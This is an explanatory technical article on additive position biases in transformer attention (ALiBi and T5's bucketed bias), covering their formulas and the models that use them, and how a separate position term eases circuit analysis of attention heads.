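# Additive position biases in attention (ALiBi and the T5 bias) and what they make easier in circuit analysis

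## What are additive position biases, and how do ALiBi and T5 compute them?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and relates them to one another through an operation called attention. Attention by itself is almost unaffected by word order, so a model's designers have to supply information about order separately. One of the simplest ways to do this is an additive position bias, a number that depends on how far apart two tokens are in the text. The model adds this number to the score that determines how strongly one token draws on the other.

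Two such biases are used in popular models. The T5 bias, which a Google team introduced in 2019 with the language model T5, comes from a small table of learned numbers. ALiBi (attention with linear biases), introduced in 2021, instead uses a fixed penalty that grows linearly with distance. Both add position to the attention score as a separate term. This may also help researchers who study how trained transformers work, though neither bias was designed for that purpose. These researchers want to know how much of a component's behaviour depends on the words and how much on their positions, and a separate position term seems to make that easier to work out. How much easier depends on some details of the arithmetic.

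### Attention heads and their circuits

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector representing that token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Attention layers move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers (MLPs) between them process each position separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) showed that these heads can be treated as fully independent, because each computes its own result and the layer's output is the sum of those results.

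An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, from the residual stream vector x_i at position i. It also computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j, from the vector x_j at every position j. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two match, and most models divide it by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The final score for a query-key pair before softmax is the attention logit. Softmax turns the logits for one query into weights by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit for one query therefore leaves the weights unchanged. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

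In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the logit to minus infinity for every key later than the query, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Encoders, which read a whole text at once, have no causal mask.

Written out in terms of the residual stream, the queries, keys and values drop out as separate objects:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

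where A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. The combined matrix W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, and it decides where the head attends. The combined matrix W_O W_V is the OV circuit, and it decides what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues defend the practice of studying the two apart with a thought experiment. Run an attention-only model once and record all its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run the model's output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, and everything non-linear about attention has gone into the patterns.

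Circuit analysis tries to find which heads and matrices in a trained network carry out a behaviour, and to state the algorithm they implement. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as reverse engineering the detailed computations of a model. The paper's standard example involves two heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. An induction head in a later layer uses that information to find an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability of predicting that token next. For example, if a text contains "A B" and later "A", the model becomes more likely to predict "B".

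Both heads in this example depend on position, which the 2021 framework left out of its main equations. Elhage and colleagues omitted it because there were several competing methods, which would have complicated the algebra. Yet their one-layer models contained a few heads that were primarily positional, including one that attends to either the present token or the previous one. In those models, a vector for each position fed into the queries and keys, so the same matrix W_Qᵀ W_K had to compare the content of tokens and select a relative offset. It could select the offset by rotating the dimensions that hold sinusoidal position information.

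### Why attention needs to be told about order

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, remark that self-attention is order-independent, an operation on sets. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey of the field, states the point as an equation. Let X be the matrix with one row per token, and let P be any permutation matrix, which shuffles the rows. Without a mask and without a position signal,

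Attn(PX) = P Attn(X).

Shuffling the rows of X shuffles the queries, keys and values in the same way, and therefore shuffles both the rows and the columns of the table of scores. Softmax works along each row and treats all columns alike, so the weights are shuffled in the same way as the scores. When the shuffled weights multiply the shuffled values, the two column shuffles cancel, leaving the output rows shuffled in the same way as the rows of X. The layer therefore computes the same vector at "bites" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Stacking more layers of this kind preserves the symmetry, so no later layer can recover who bit whom.

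The causal mask makes attention sensitive to token order even without a position signal, though only partly in the first layer. There, the output at the last token depends on which tokens came before it but not on their order, so "dog bites man" and "bites dog man" give the same vector at "man". A second layer can tell the two apart because the first layer produces different vectors at "dog", which can attend only to itself in the first text but also to "bites" in the second. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a report on design experiments for the open model BLOOM, accordingly distinguishes bidirectional models, which require position embeddings, from autoregressive ones, which can rely on the mask alone. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports, citing earlier work, that models trained with only the mask come close to models with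 the original sinusoidal position vectors on zero-shot tests. The mask still provides order information when a designer adds a position bias.

### The logit as a sum

Position can enter a transformer at several points. The original transformer added a position vector p_i to each token embedding e_i. Queries and keys are both computed from these sums, so their dot product expands into four terms: content with content, position with position, and two mixed terms. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, instead rotates each query and key through angles proportional to its position. The dot product becomes q_iᵀ R k_j, where the rotation R depends only on the distance j − i, so RoPE encodes relative position. But because R sits between the query and the key, the effect of distance depends on what the two vectors contain.

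An additive bias goes in later, after the query and key have met. For a query at position i and a key at position j in head h,

attention logit = content score + position bias = q_i · k_j / √d + b_h(i − j).

The content score comes from the query-key dot product. The position bias depends only on the head and the distance. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, write the sum of the two for a whole sequence as a matrix of content logits plus a matrix B, and show that several published methods differ only in how they set the entries of B.

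Adding B restores word order information because each bias depends on a pair of positions, not on the tokens in them. If two tokens swap places, their content scores move with them but B stays the same, so the sum of content scores and biases changes.

Li's survey describes an earlier relative scheme, by Shaw and colleagues in 2018, in which the model learned a vector a for each distance and added it to the key. The score therefore contained a term q_i · a, so how much a head favoured tokens three places back depended on the query. Raffel and colleagues present their bias as a simplification of such schemes that replaces the vector with a scalar. With a scalar, a head that favours tokens three places back does so by the same amount whatever the query and key.

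### ALiBi

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, chose about the simplest function of distance that could work. In a causal model the ALiBi bias for a key at distance i − j is

b_h(i − j) = −m_h × (i − j),

where m_h is a positive number called the slope. The current token, at distance 0, pays nothing. The token before it pays m, the one before that 2m, and so on back to the start of the text. The model uses no position vectors anywhere else. ALiBi also adds nothing to the values, so a head's output carries no explicit position information.

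Each head has its own slope. For a model with H heads, where H is a power of two, head h gets

m_h = 2^(−8h/H).

With 8 heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/256. With 16 heads they are, to three figures, 0.707, 0.5, 0.354, 0.25, 0.177, 0.125, 0.0884, 0.0625, 0.0442, 0.0313, 0.0221, 0.0156, 0.0110, 0.00781, 0.00552 and 0.00391. To get the longer list, Press and colleagues inserted the geometric mean between each neighbouring pair in the shorter one and added 1/√2 at the top. The slopes always decrease from head 1 to the last head. The smallest is 1/256 however many heads there are, while the largest approaches 1 as heads are added, reaching 0.841 with 32 heads.

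Suppose a query can attend to only two tokens, the current one with a content score of 1.5 and one four places back with a content score of 3. On content alone, the earlier token gets most of the attention. In head 1 of an 8-head model, the slope is 1/2, so a penalty of 4 × 1/2 = 2 lowers the earlier token's logit to 1 and it gets 38% of the attention. In head 8, the penalty is only 4/256, or about 0.016, and the earlier token gets 82%. If all content scores were equal, the slope alone would determine the head's attention pattern, which is then called its positional kernel.

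Slopes are not learned. Press and colleagues tried making them trainable, but the models performed poorly on long inputs and training slowed by 3%. They then tried around ten sets of slopes by hand. The sets that worked best had all their values between 0 and 1, packed more densely towards 0. The exact choice did not matter much, since even slopes drawn at random from an exponential distribution sometimes did well, though with high variance. Every layer uses the same set. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *When Attention Goes Blind*, a study of numerical underflow in ALiBi models, and note that most published models have kept the original schedule. Head 5 of the first layer and head 5 of the last therefore have identical position biases, and anyone who knows a head's index and the number of heads can calculate its bias without inspecting the model.

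That last claim needs two qualifications for anyone who works with real checkpoints.

The formula above would still give slopes when the number of heads is not a power of two, but the standard code does not use it in that case. The annotated implementation *Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi)* explains that the code takes the slopes for the nearest smaller power of two and then appends as many more as it needs. According to a comment in the version that the chip maker Cerebras documents, this is because the schedule has some good properties only when the head count is a power of two. The extra slopes come from the schedule for twice as many heads, taking every other entry from the steep end. The largest BLOOM model has 112 heads, so its first 64 follow 2^(−h/8) and end at 1/256. Head 65 then starts again at 2^(−1/16), about 0.958, which makes it the steepest head in the layer. Head 112 has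 a slope of about 0.016, about four times that of head 64. Ranking such a model's heads by steepness requires computing the slopes, because they do not decrease steadily with head index.

The code may also add a different bias from the one in the formula. The penalty −m(i − j) equals −mi + mj, and −mi has no effect on the softmax because it is the same for all of a query's keys. Some implementations, including those of BLOOM and Falcon according to Schröder and colleagues, therefore add only mj, which grows with the key's absolute position. The attention weights are the same in exact arithmetic, but the raw logits climb steadily through the text, and someone who prints them may mistake this for an effect of absolute position on attention. Subtracting mi from each row makes the bias depend only on distance again.

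Press and colleagues specify that the √d scaling applies to the dot product but not to the bias. The slope is therefore in the units of the final logit, so the content score to compare it with is the one after division by √d.

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so Press and colleagues designed ALiBi to let a model train on short sequences and still work on longer ones, which they call extrapolation. They measured it by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a corpus of Wikipedia articles, a model with sinusoidal position vectors trained on 512 tokens improved with at most about 20 extra tokens. A model with rotary encoding improved for about 200 extra tokens, and one with the T5 bias for about 600. The ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 19.73 at that length and 18.40 at 3,072 tokens, slightly better than the 18.67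 of a sinusoidal model trained on 3,072 tokens. An ALiBi model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 1,024 tokens, did as well at 2,048 tokens as a sinusoidal model trained at that length, while training 11% faster and using 11% less memory.

This is only weak evidence that the model uses distant text. In the larger experiments, perplexity was best at about twice the training length and then levelled off. Press and colleagues attribute most of ALiBi's advantage over the sinusoidal method to a reduction in what they call the early token curse. When a text is split into separate pieces for evaluation, the first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because they have little context. Longer pieces mean fewer such tokens, so a model can benefit from them without attending very far back.

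### The T5 bias

T5 also adds a bias to the content score, but takes it from a table of learned scalars rather than a formula. The table has 32 entries for each head, too few to give every distance its own entry, so each entry covers a range of distances, called a bucket. For each query and key, the model finds the bucket that contains the distance between them, looks up the head's entry for that bucket, and adds it to the content score. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), which reuses the T5 bias in a newer encoder, describes the intent as distinguishing finely between short distances and more coarsely between long ones.

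T5 has two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and the conversion differs between them. In the decoder the causal mask rules out later keys, so all 32 buckets can go to distances looking backwards. Li and colleagues give the rule in an appendix to their paper. For a distance n = i − j:

- if n is less than 16, the bucket is n itself;
- otherwise the bucket is 16 + ⌊16 × log(n/16) / log(128/16)⌋, but never more than 31.

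The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The first sixteen buckets each hold one distance, from 0 to 15. After that, the buckets widen roughly in proportion to distance. Bucket 16 covers distances 16 to 18, bucket 24 covers 46 to 51, and bucket 30 covers 99 to 112.

In the encoder a key may stand on either side of the query, and the table has to serve both. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, set out this version from the public code. Entries 0 to 15 serve the query's own position and earlier keys, and entries 16 to 31 serve later keys. With only half the entries for each direction, the exact buckets stop sooner. For an earlier key at distance n:

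- if n is less than 8, the bucket is n;
- otherwise the bucket is 8 + ⌊8 × log(n/8) / log(128/8)⌋, but never more than 15.

For a later key at the same distance, the entry number is 16 higher. Entry 16 is never used, because distance 0 goes to entry 0. For earlier keys, the wide buckets cover distances 8 to 11, 12 to 15, 16 to 22, 23 to 31, 32 to 45, 46 to 63, 64 to 90, and 91 and above.

For example, distance 3 is in the exact range of both rules. At distance 20, the decoder's formula gives 16 + ⌊16 × 0.107⌋ = 16 + 1 = 17, and the encoder's gives 8 + ⌊8 × 0.330⌋ = 8 + 2 = 10. At distance 200, the formulas would give 35 and 17, both above the limit, so both rules use their last bucket.

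| Distance | Decoder bucket | Encoder bucket, earlier key | Encoder bucket, later key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 26 |
| 200 | 31 | 15 | 31 |

Because the bucket number is capped, T5's last bucket covers every distance from 113 up in the decoder and from 91 up in the encoder. The usual description, including the one by Raffel and colleagues, is that the buckets grow up to a distance of 128 and all longer distances share one bucket. This is true, but it suggests that the sharing starts later than it does. Published versions of the formula vary slightly. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies by 15 where the rule above multiplies by 16, which would make the last bucket start at exactly 128 when the maximum distance is 128. The rule in the code is the right one for fitting or plotting the bias of a real T5 checkpoint.

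T5 uses the same bias for every distance in its last bucket, so the bias does not explicitly distinguish distance 150 from distance 1,500 within a layer. Raffel and colleagues note that later layers can still become sensitive to larger offsets by combining local information from earlier ones. ALiBi's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing with distance.

In T5, a bucket number selects a learned bias, which can be positive or negative and need not fall with distance. The theoretical paper *Understanding the Expressive Power and Mechanisms of Transformer for Sequence Modeling* (2024) instead sets the bias equal to minus the bucket number. This gives a fixed penalty with a logarithmic rate of decay, which is a reasonable simplification for proving theorems. Chi and colleagues plotted the learned biases for the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. They found one head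 whose bias favours nearby tokens and another whose bias suppresses nearby tokens but not distant ones. ALiBi could not produce the second pattern with any positive slope, because its penalty always grows with distance.

The two schemes also treat direction differently. In encoders, ALiBi can use the absolute distance |i − j|, as Li and colleagues write it, so a key five places to the left gets the same penalty as a key five places to the right. The bias alone then cannot distinguish keys before the query from keys after it. T5's encoder bias can, because it has separate entries for the two sides.

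Raffel and colleagues share the position parameters across all layers for efficiency, but give each head within a layer its own. A stack with 12 heads per layer therefore has 12 × 32 = 384 position parameters, however many layers it has. A head in layer 2 has the same bias as the head with the same index in layer 20. This is also true in ALiBi, but T5's values are learned, and the same values have to work for every layer.

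Whether T5 divides the dot product by √d is harder to settle from the literature. Raffel and colleagues sum up their departures from the original transformer as a simplified layer normalisation, a different placement of that normalisation, and the new position scheme. Scaling does not appear among them, which would suggest that they kept it, and Li's survey writes the T5 score with the division. *Foundations of Large Language Models* states the opposite, that T5 removes the rescaling. The textbook is right about the released models, whose code adds the bias to the bare dot product. In T5, then, one should compare a head's bias with the undivided product:

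attention logit = q_i · k_j + b_h(bucket(i − j)).

Dividing by √d out of habit would understate the content scores, by a factor of 8 for a head with 64 dimensions.

Looking up the T5 bias in its table also takes time. In experiments by Press and colleagues, a model with the T5 bias trained at least twice as slowly as a sinusoidal one. This cancelled the time saved by training on shorter sequences, so they looked for a faster bias. They add that another team, using different hardware and software, had measured a slowdown of only 8.7%. ALiBi needs no lookup because its penalties can be written into the mask that a causal model already adds to its logits, though this requires storing a separate copy of the mask for each head.

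### Other additive biases, and the models that use them

Later work has mostly varied the function. KERPLE, from 2022, replaces the straight line with a logarithmic curve, −r₁ log(1 + r₂n), or a power of the distance, −r₁n^r₂, and learns r₁ and r₂ in training. Li and colleagues' FIRE divides the distance by the query's position, both on a logarithmic scale, and passes the result through a small neural network. In long texts, the bias for a given distance therefore changes with the query's position. Schröder and colleagues know of no use of either method outside research.

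ALiBi did spread for a time. The largest public example is BLOOM, which the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022 in sizes up to 176 billion parameters. BigScience chose ALiBi after comparing it directly with rotary encoding. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* gives an average zero-shot score of 43.70 with ALiBi and 41.46 with rotary encoding, for models trained on 112 billion tokens. Schröder and colleagues listed the ALiBi models they could find in publications and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The main public families from their list are below.

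| Family | Type | Heads per layer | Training length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 560M to 176B | decoder, 46 languages and code | 16 to 112 | 2,048 |
| Falcon-RW, 1B and 7B | decoder, English | 32 and 64 | 2,048 |
| MPT-7B | decoder, English | 32 | 2,048 (65,536 for the StoryWriter version) |
| Baichuan-13B | decoder, Chinese and English | 40 | 4,096 |
| BTLM-3B-8k | decoder, English | 32 | 8,192 |
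| Jais, 590M to 30B | decoder, Arabic and English | 12 to 56 | 2,048 to 16,384 |
| Jina Embeddings v2 | encoder, English | 12 | 8,192 |
| MosaicBERT | encoder, English | 12 | 128 to 2,048 |

Several of these models, including Baichuan-13B, most of the Jais models and both encoders, have head counts that are not powers of two, so the appended slopes are common and not unique to the largest BLOOM model.

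The main Falcon models use rotary encoding, while the two Falcon-RW models use ALiBi. The shared name causes some confusion, with Li's survey listing Falcon as an ALiBi model and Chi and colleagues listing it as rotary. According to the Falcon team's report, the team compared the two methods at 1 and 3 billion parameters and concluded that rotary encoding might offer only a limited advantage, but adopted it for the main series in line with other large models. A related group trained the Falcon-RW models to test a web dataset.

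Outside this list, rotary encoding is now the default. As of August 2026, Li's survey lists some form of it for the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3, DeepSeek and GLM-5 models. Kimi K3 instead adds no explicit position signal to its queries and keys and gets order from a recurrent component, and GPT-4's developers have not disclosed their method. No model in the survey newer than Falcon uses a plain additive bias, so analysts studying such a bias in a large trained model must rely mostly on checkpoints released in 2023 or earlier.

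## What can an analyst read from the weights when position is a separate term?

An additive bias makes the attention logit a sum. Softmax exponentiates that sum, which turns it into a product. Write s_ij for the content score of the query at position i and the key at position j. The attention weight in head h is then

A_ij = exp(s_ij) × exp(b_h(i − j)) / Z_i,

where Z_i adds up the same product over every key the query can attend to. The tokens' vectors determine exp(s_ij), while exp(b_h(i − j)) depends only on the head and the distance. In ALiBi this position factor is a power of a single number. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) writes it as γ^(i−j), with γ = e^(−m), so each extra step back multiplies a key's weight by γ before normalisation. For a slope of 1/2, γ is about 0.607, and for a slope of 1/256 it is about 0.996.

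All of a query's keys share the same Z_i, so it cancels when one divides the weight on key j by the weight on another key k. Taking logarithms gives

log(A_ij / A_ik) = (s_ij − s_ik) + (b_h(i − j) − b_h(i − k)).

In every layer of any model with an additive bias, the log-odds of attending to key j rather than key k exactly equal the difference between their content scores plus the difference between their biases. Other tokens can affect these log-odds only by changing the vectors used to compute the two content scores.

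In ALiBi the bias difference is m(j − k), so a key's score gains m relative to another key's for each token it is closer to the query. A lead of 3 in content score therefore offsets 6 tokens of extra distance in a head with slope 1/2, and 768 tokens in a head with slope 1/256.

### Why the weights do not split in the same way

Suppose a query can attend to four tokens, at distances 0 to 3, with content scores of 0, 0, 3 and 0, so only the token two places back matches the query.

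| Distance | Content score | Logit, slope 1/2 | Weight, slope 1/2 | Logit, slope 1/256 | Weight, slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8% | 0 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 6.6% | −0.004 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 80.2% | 2.992 | 87.0% |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.4% | −0.012 | 4.3% |

With slope 1/2, the log-odds of the matching token against the current one are 3 − 1 = 2, so the matching token gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention. With slope 1/256, the log-odds are 2.992 and it gets about 19.9 times as much.

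If the content score at distance 1 in the steep head rises from 0 to 3, the weight on the token at distance 2 drops from 80% to 36%, although that token's own content score and bias have not changed. The log-odds between it and the current token are still 2. The weights share a denominator, so raising one key's score lowers the weight on every other key.

For the same reason, how much of the original 80% is due to position depends on whether the biases or the content scores are added first. Without either, each token would get 25%. Adding the biases first lowers the matching token's weight to 16.7%, a drop of about 8 percentage points. Adding the content scores first raises the weight to 87.0%, and the biases then lower it by about 7 points. In either order, the biases lower the matching token's log-odds against the current token by exactly 1. Logits or log-odds are therefore better for dividing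 credit between position and content. The analyst still needs the weights, because the head uses them to average the values it copies.

Adding a constant to all of a query's logits also leaves the softmax output unchanged, which limits what an analyst can infer from the raw numbers. Elhage and colleagues warn that QK scores are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. A content score of 5 may be the highest in one query's row and the lowest in another's. Likewise, adding 5 to all 32 of a head's T5 bias entries would change nothing, so a positive entry does not by itself mean that the head favours those distances. Only differences between a head's entries matter, so it is sensible to subtract the value for distance 0 before plotting them.

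### The positional kernel

With equal content scores, the content factor would cancel too, which gives a formula for the head's positional kernel:

κ(n) = exp(b_h(n)) / Σ exp(b_h(n′)),

where the sum runs over all the distances available to the query. In the four-token example, the kernel for slope 1/2 is 45.5%, 27.6%, 16.7% and 10.2%. For slope 1/256 it is almost flat, with each token getting close to 25%.

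The term comes from *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The original version of the post also proposed a measure of a kernel's width, the effective token count:

effective token count = 1 / Σ κ(n)².

A kernel has an effective token count of 50 if it spreads its weight evenly over 50 tokens, and 1 if it puts all its weight on a single token. In the example, the counts are 3.1 for slope 1/2 and almost exactly 4 for slope 1/256. The counts for real heads exclude the first few positions of the text, because heads in later layers often attend to an initial marker token when they are otherwise inactive.

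The kernel also gives another way to write the attention weight:

A_ij = κ(i − j) exp(s_ij) / D_i,

where D_i is the average of exp(s) over the query's keys, weighted by the kernel. If the content factors of different tokens behaved like independent draws, the variance of D_i would be the variance of a single factor divided by the effective token count. In a head with a wide kernel and a weak response to content, D_i therefore changes little from one stretch of similar text to another. Treating it as a constant makes the weights themselves split into a position factor and a content factor, approximately.

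The post uses this to study GPT-2 small, where six heads in the first layer have similar, slowly decaying kernels. The author measured these heads' denominators on one sample text, then used only those and the weights to calculate how much each word in the vocabulary would push each of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP layer. About 100 neurons responded strongly to at least one word. Most of these tracked something recognisable, such as a topic or a language, and one responded positively to "favour" and "colour" and negatively to "favor" and "color".

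GPT-2 has no separate position term. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its keys mix content and position. The post therefore constructs a position term by treating each key as a content part plus a position part that is the same in every text. To estimate the position part in later layers, the original version averaged a head's keys at each position over about 500 samples of web text, which assumes that the average content is the same at every position. The kernel can also differ between queries, because the position part affects the logit through a dot product with the query, but in the post's results it usually keeps its general shape.

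With ALiBi and T5, an analyst does not need to estimate the position bias. A T5 head's kernel is the softmax of its learned entries, one for each available distance, and does not depend on the query's content. For ALiBi, the *alibi_utils* module of TransformerLens, a software library for circuit analysis, computes the slopes for BLOOM and Falcon from the number of heads alone, because an ALiBi head's kernel is not in the learned weights. The kernel may not describe everything a head does with position, since content scores in later layers can also carry positional information.

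ALiBi's kernels always decay exponentially, and GPT-2 learned something close to this shape without having it built in. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that six heads in that layer attend to earlier tokens with an exponential decay over roughly 50 tokens. Other heads in the same layer have nearly uniform kernels, which the gentlest ALiBi slopes approximate over short texts.

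### A first-layer head as a table and a slope

In the first layer of an ALiBi model, the residual stream at each position holds only the embedding of the token there. No position vector has gone in, and no earlier layer has moved information between positions. The content score therefore depends only on which two tokens are involved. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. All the possible content scores of a head form the table

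S = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E / √d,

leaving normalisation and bias vectors aside for the moment. If the query token is a and the key token is b, the logit is

S(a, b) − m × distance.

The table, the slope and the causal mask together determine the head's attention pattern on any text. An analyst can look up the scores for a sentence, subtract the penalties and apply softmax, all without running the model. For a first-layer head in T5, the analyst can use the same kind of table without the division by √d, and replace the slope with the head's 32 learned biases.

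The table also shows that such a head cannot score "not" highest at one place back and "never" highest at five places back, because S(a, b) is the same at every distance. If S is 2 points higher for "never" than for "not" with some query token, it is 2 points higher wherever the two words stand, and the slope adds the same penalty per token of distance to both. The head also cannot use the surrounding words to score two occurrences of "bank" differently.

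A head's table of scores for every pair of query and key tokens is hard to read because it is so large. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives some 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues note, and BLOOM's vocabulary of about 250,000 gives over 60 billion for each head. The table is much simpler than its size suggests, because it is a product of matrices whose narrowest dimension is that of the head, often 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such products in factored form and multiplying out only the parts needed. An analyst can then search a query token's row for the largest entries, which show the tokens it attends to most readily at equal distance. A complete description of the head is still a very long list, and the position bias does not help to summarize it.

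In later layers, the same equation holds with residual stream vectors in place of embeddings. Those vectors depend on the rest of the text, so there is no longer a fixed table of token pairs.

### Normalisation and bias vectors

Most real models complicate the content score by applying layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, to the residual stream before computing queries and keys. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each component by a learned number and adds a learned offset. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices and bias vectors. The division is harder to remove because the standard deviation differs from vector to vector.

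Normalisation causes no difficulty in the first layer of an ALiBi model. Each vector is the embedding of one token, so an analyst can normalise every column of W_E once and use the result in the table. BLOOM normalises its embeddings once more before the first layer, but that step also acts on each token separately, so the analyst can include it in the table in the same way.

In GPT-2, the input to LayerNorm is the sum of a word part and a position part. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of that sum, so the same word contributes a slightly different amount to the key at different positions. The key therefore can't be split exactly into content and position, even in the first layer. The approximate keys in *Positional kernels of attention heads* typically shift about 5% of a head's attention to other tokens, an error that is hard to see in a plot of the pattern. *Positional embeddings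 in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) offers a possible reason the error is so small. After the first 100 or so positions, the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately, which would keep the scaling fairly steady.

LayerNorm affects the balance between content and position in an ALiBi or T5 model. The model adds the bias after the dot product, so normalisation rescales the content score but not the bias. Suppose a head responds to some feature in the query's vector, and the rest of the vector grows while this feature stays the same size. Dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the feature's contribution to the content scores but leaves the distance penalties unchanged, so the head attends more according to position. An analyst therefore needs the content scores from actual text to tell how positional a head is in a later layer, because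 comparing a slope with the size of W_Q and W_K is not enough.

The other complication is that many models, BLOOM among them, add a learned bias vector to each query and key. These vectors have nothing to do with the position bias, despite the name. With q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K, the dot product becomes

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ b_K.

Neither term with b_K contains x_j, so each is the same for all of a query's keys and softmax removes it. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves this and also checks it on trained models. Replacing the key bias vectors of a large RoBERTa model with random numbers between −5 and 5 left its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews unchanged at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query bias vectors lowered it to 70.1%.

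The term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j affects the attention weights because it differs between keys. As *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) explains, it scores each key on its content alone, whatever the query. In the first layer it is one number per vocabulary token, which an analyst can add to every entry in that token's column of S. The analyst can drop the key bias vector.

### ALiBi as one extra coordinate on the keys

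Because of the same cancellation, the code for BLOOM and Falcon can add only mj to each logit under a causal mask. This key-only form of ALiBi also has a simple interpretation in the QK circuit.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe in *FlashBias* that the full table of distances i − j has rank 2, because each entry is the dot product of a query vector [1, i] and a key vector [−j, 1]. They use such factors to speed up attention, since a graphics processor can append a few coordinates to the queries and keys instead of reading a large table of biases from memory. Softmax makes one of the two coordinates redundant. An ALiBi head under a causal mask is therefore equivalent to an ordinary dot-product head whose keys have one extra coordinate, equal to the position j, and whose queries all have m√d in that coordinate. The factor √d offsets the division by √d in attention. The bias is then a rank-one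 term, with the same row m, 2m, 3m, … for every query.

Like the query bias term that survives the softmax, ALiBi acts as a score on each key that doesn't depend on the query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) studies a learned bias of this kind, computed from each token, and describes its exponential as a positive gate on that token. ALiBi's gate is e^(mj), which grows by the same factor from each position to the next. Recent tokens get the largest gates only because the causal mask hides the tokens after the query, whose gates would be larger still.

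In an ALiBi head with slope m, the bias difference between two keys stays the same as the text continues. If one key is ten tokens later than the other, its advantage is 10m whether both are nearby or a thousand tokens back. Only a linear function of distance has this property, because a bias b(i − j) can split into a part that depends on the query position i and a part that depends on the key position j only if moving the query forward by one token changes the bias by the same amount for every key. In a T5 decoder, two keys ten tokens apart may have very different biases when they are close to the query and identical ones when both are in the last bucket. An analyst comparing keys in a T5 head therefore needs the query's position as well as the keys' positions.

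The shortcut of using only mj as the bias fails in bidirectional encoders, where the penalty is −m|i − j|. This equals −mi + mj for a key before the query, but mi − mj for a key after it. The i terms have opposite signs, so softmax cannot remove them. Using mj anyway would give the last token of the text the largest bonus for every query. Ofir Press explains in *Modifying ALiBi for Encoder-Attention or Cross-Attention*, a note for people adapting the published code, that the code's quick method of building the biases is correct only for the current token and earlier ones. A small set of extra query and key coordinates cannot replace the penalty either, because the table of absolute distances for N tokens has full rank, and removing a constant from each row lowers the rank by at most one.

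Encoder designers have handled this in several ways. *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) describes an encoder that mirrors the biases on the two sides of the query. Press also suggests letting half the heads attend only to the left and the other half only to the right, which would restore the key-only form, with a bias of mj in the left-attending heads and −mj in the right-attending ones. ICLR Blogposts' *Masked Language Model with ALiBi and CLAP head* describes a third option, which reduces the penalty on later keys by half a step so that no earlier key has the same penalty as a later one.

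In the mirrored version, reversing a text leaves the absolute distances between its words unchanged, so without any other cue, the network must produce the same vectors in reverse order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would again give the same vector at "bites". But encoders usually place a special token at the start of the text, and later layers can work out direction from how far each word is from that token. Because the mirrored bias is the same on both sides, a head that appears to prefer the left must get this preference from its content scores. In the ICLR blog post's small-scale tests, the mirrored and half-step versions predicted hidden words almost equally well.

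### The same work under other position schemes

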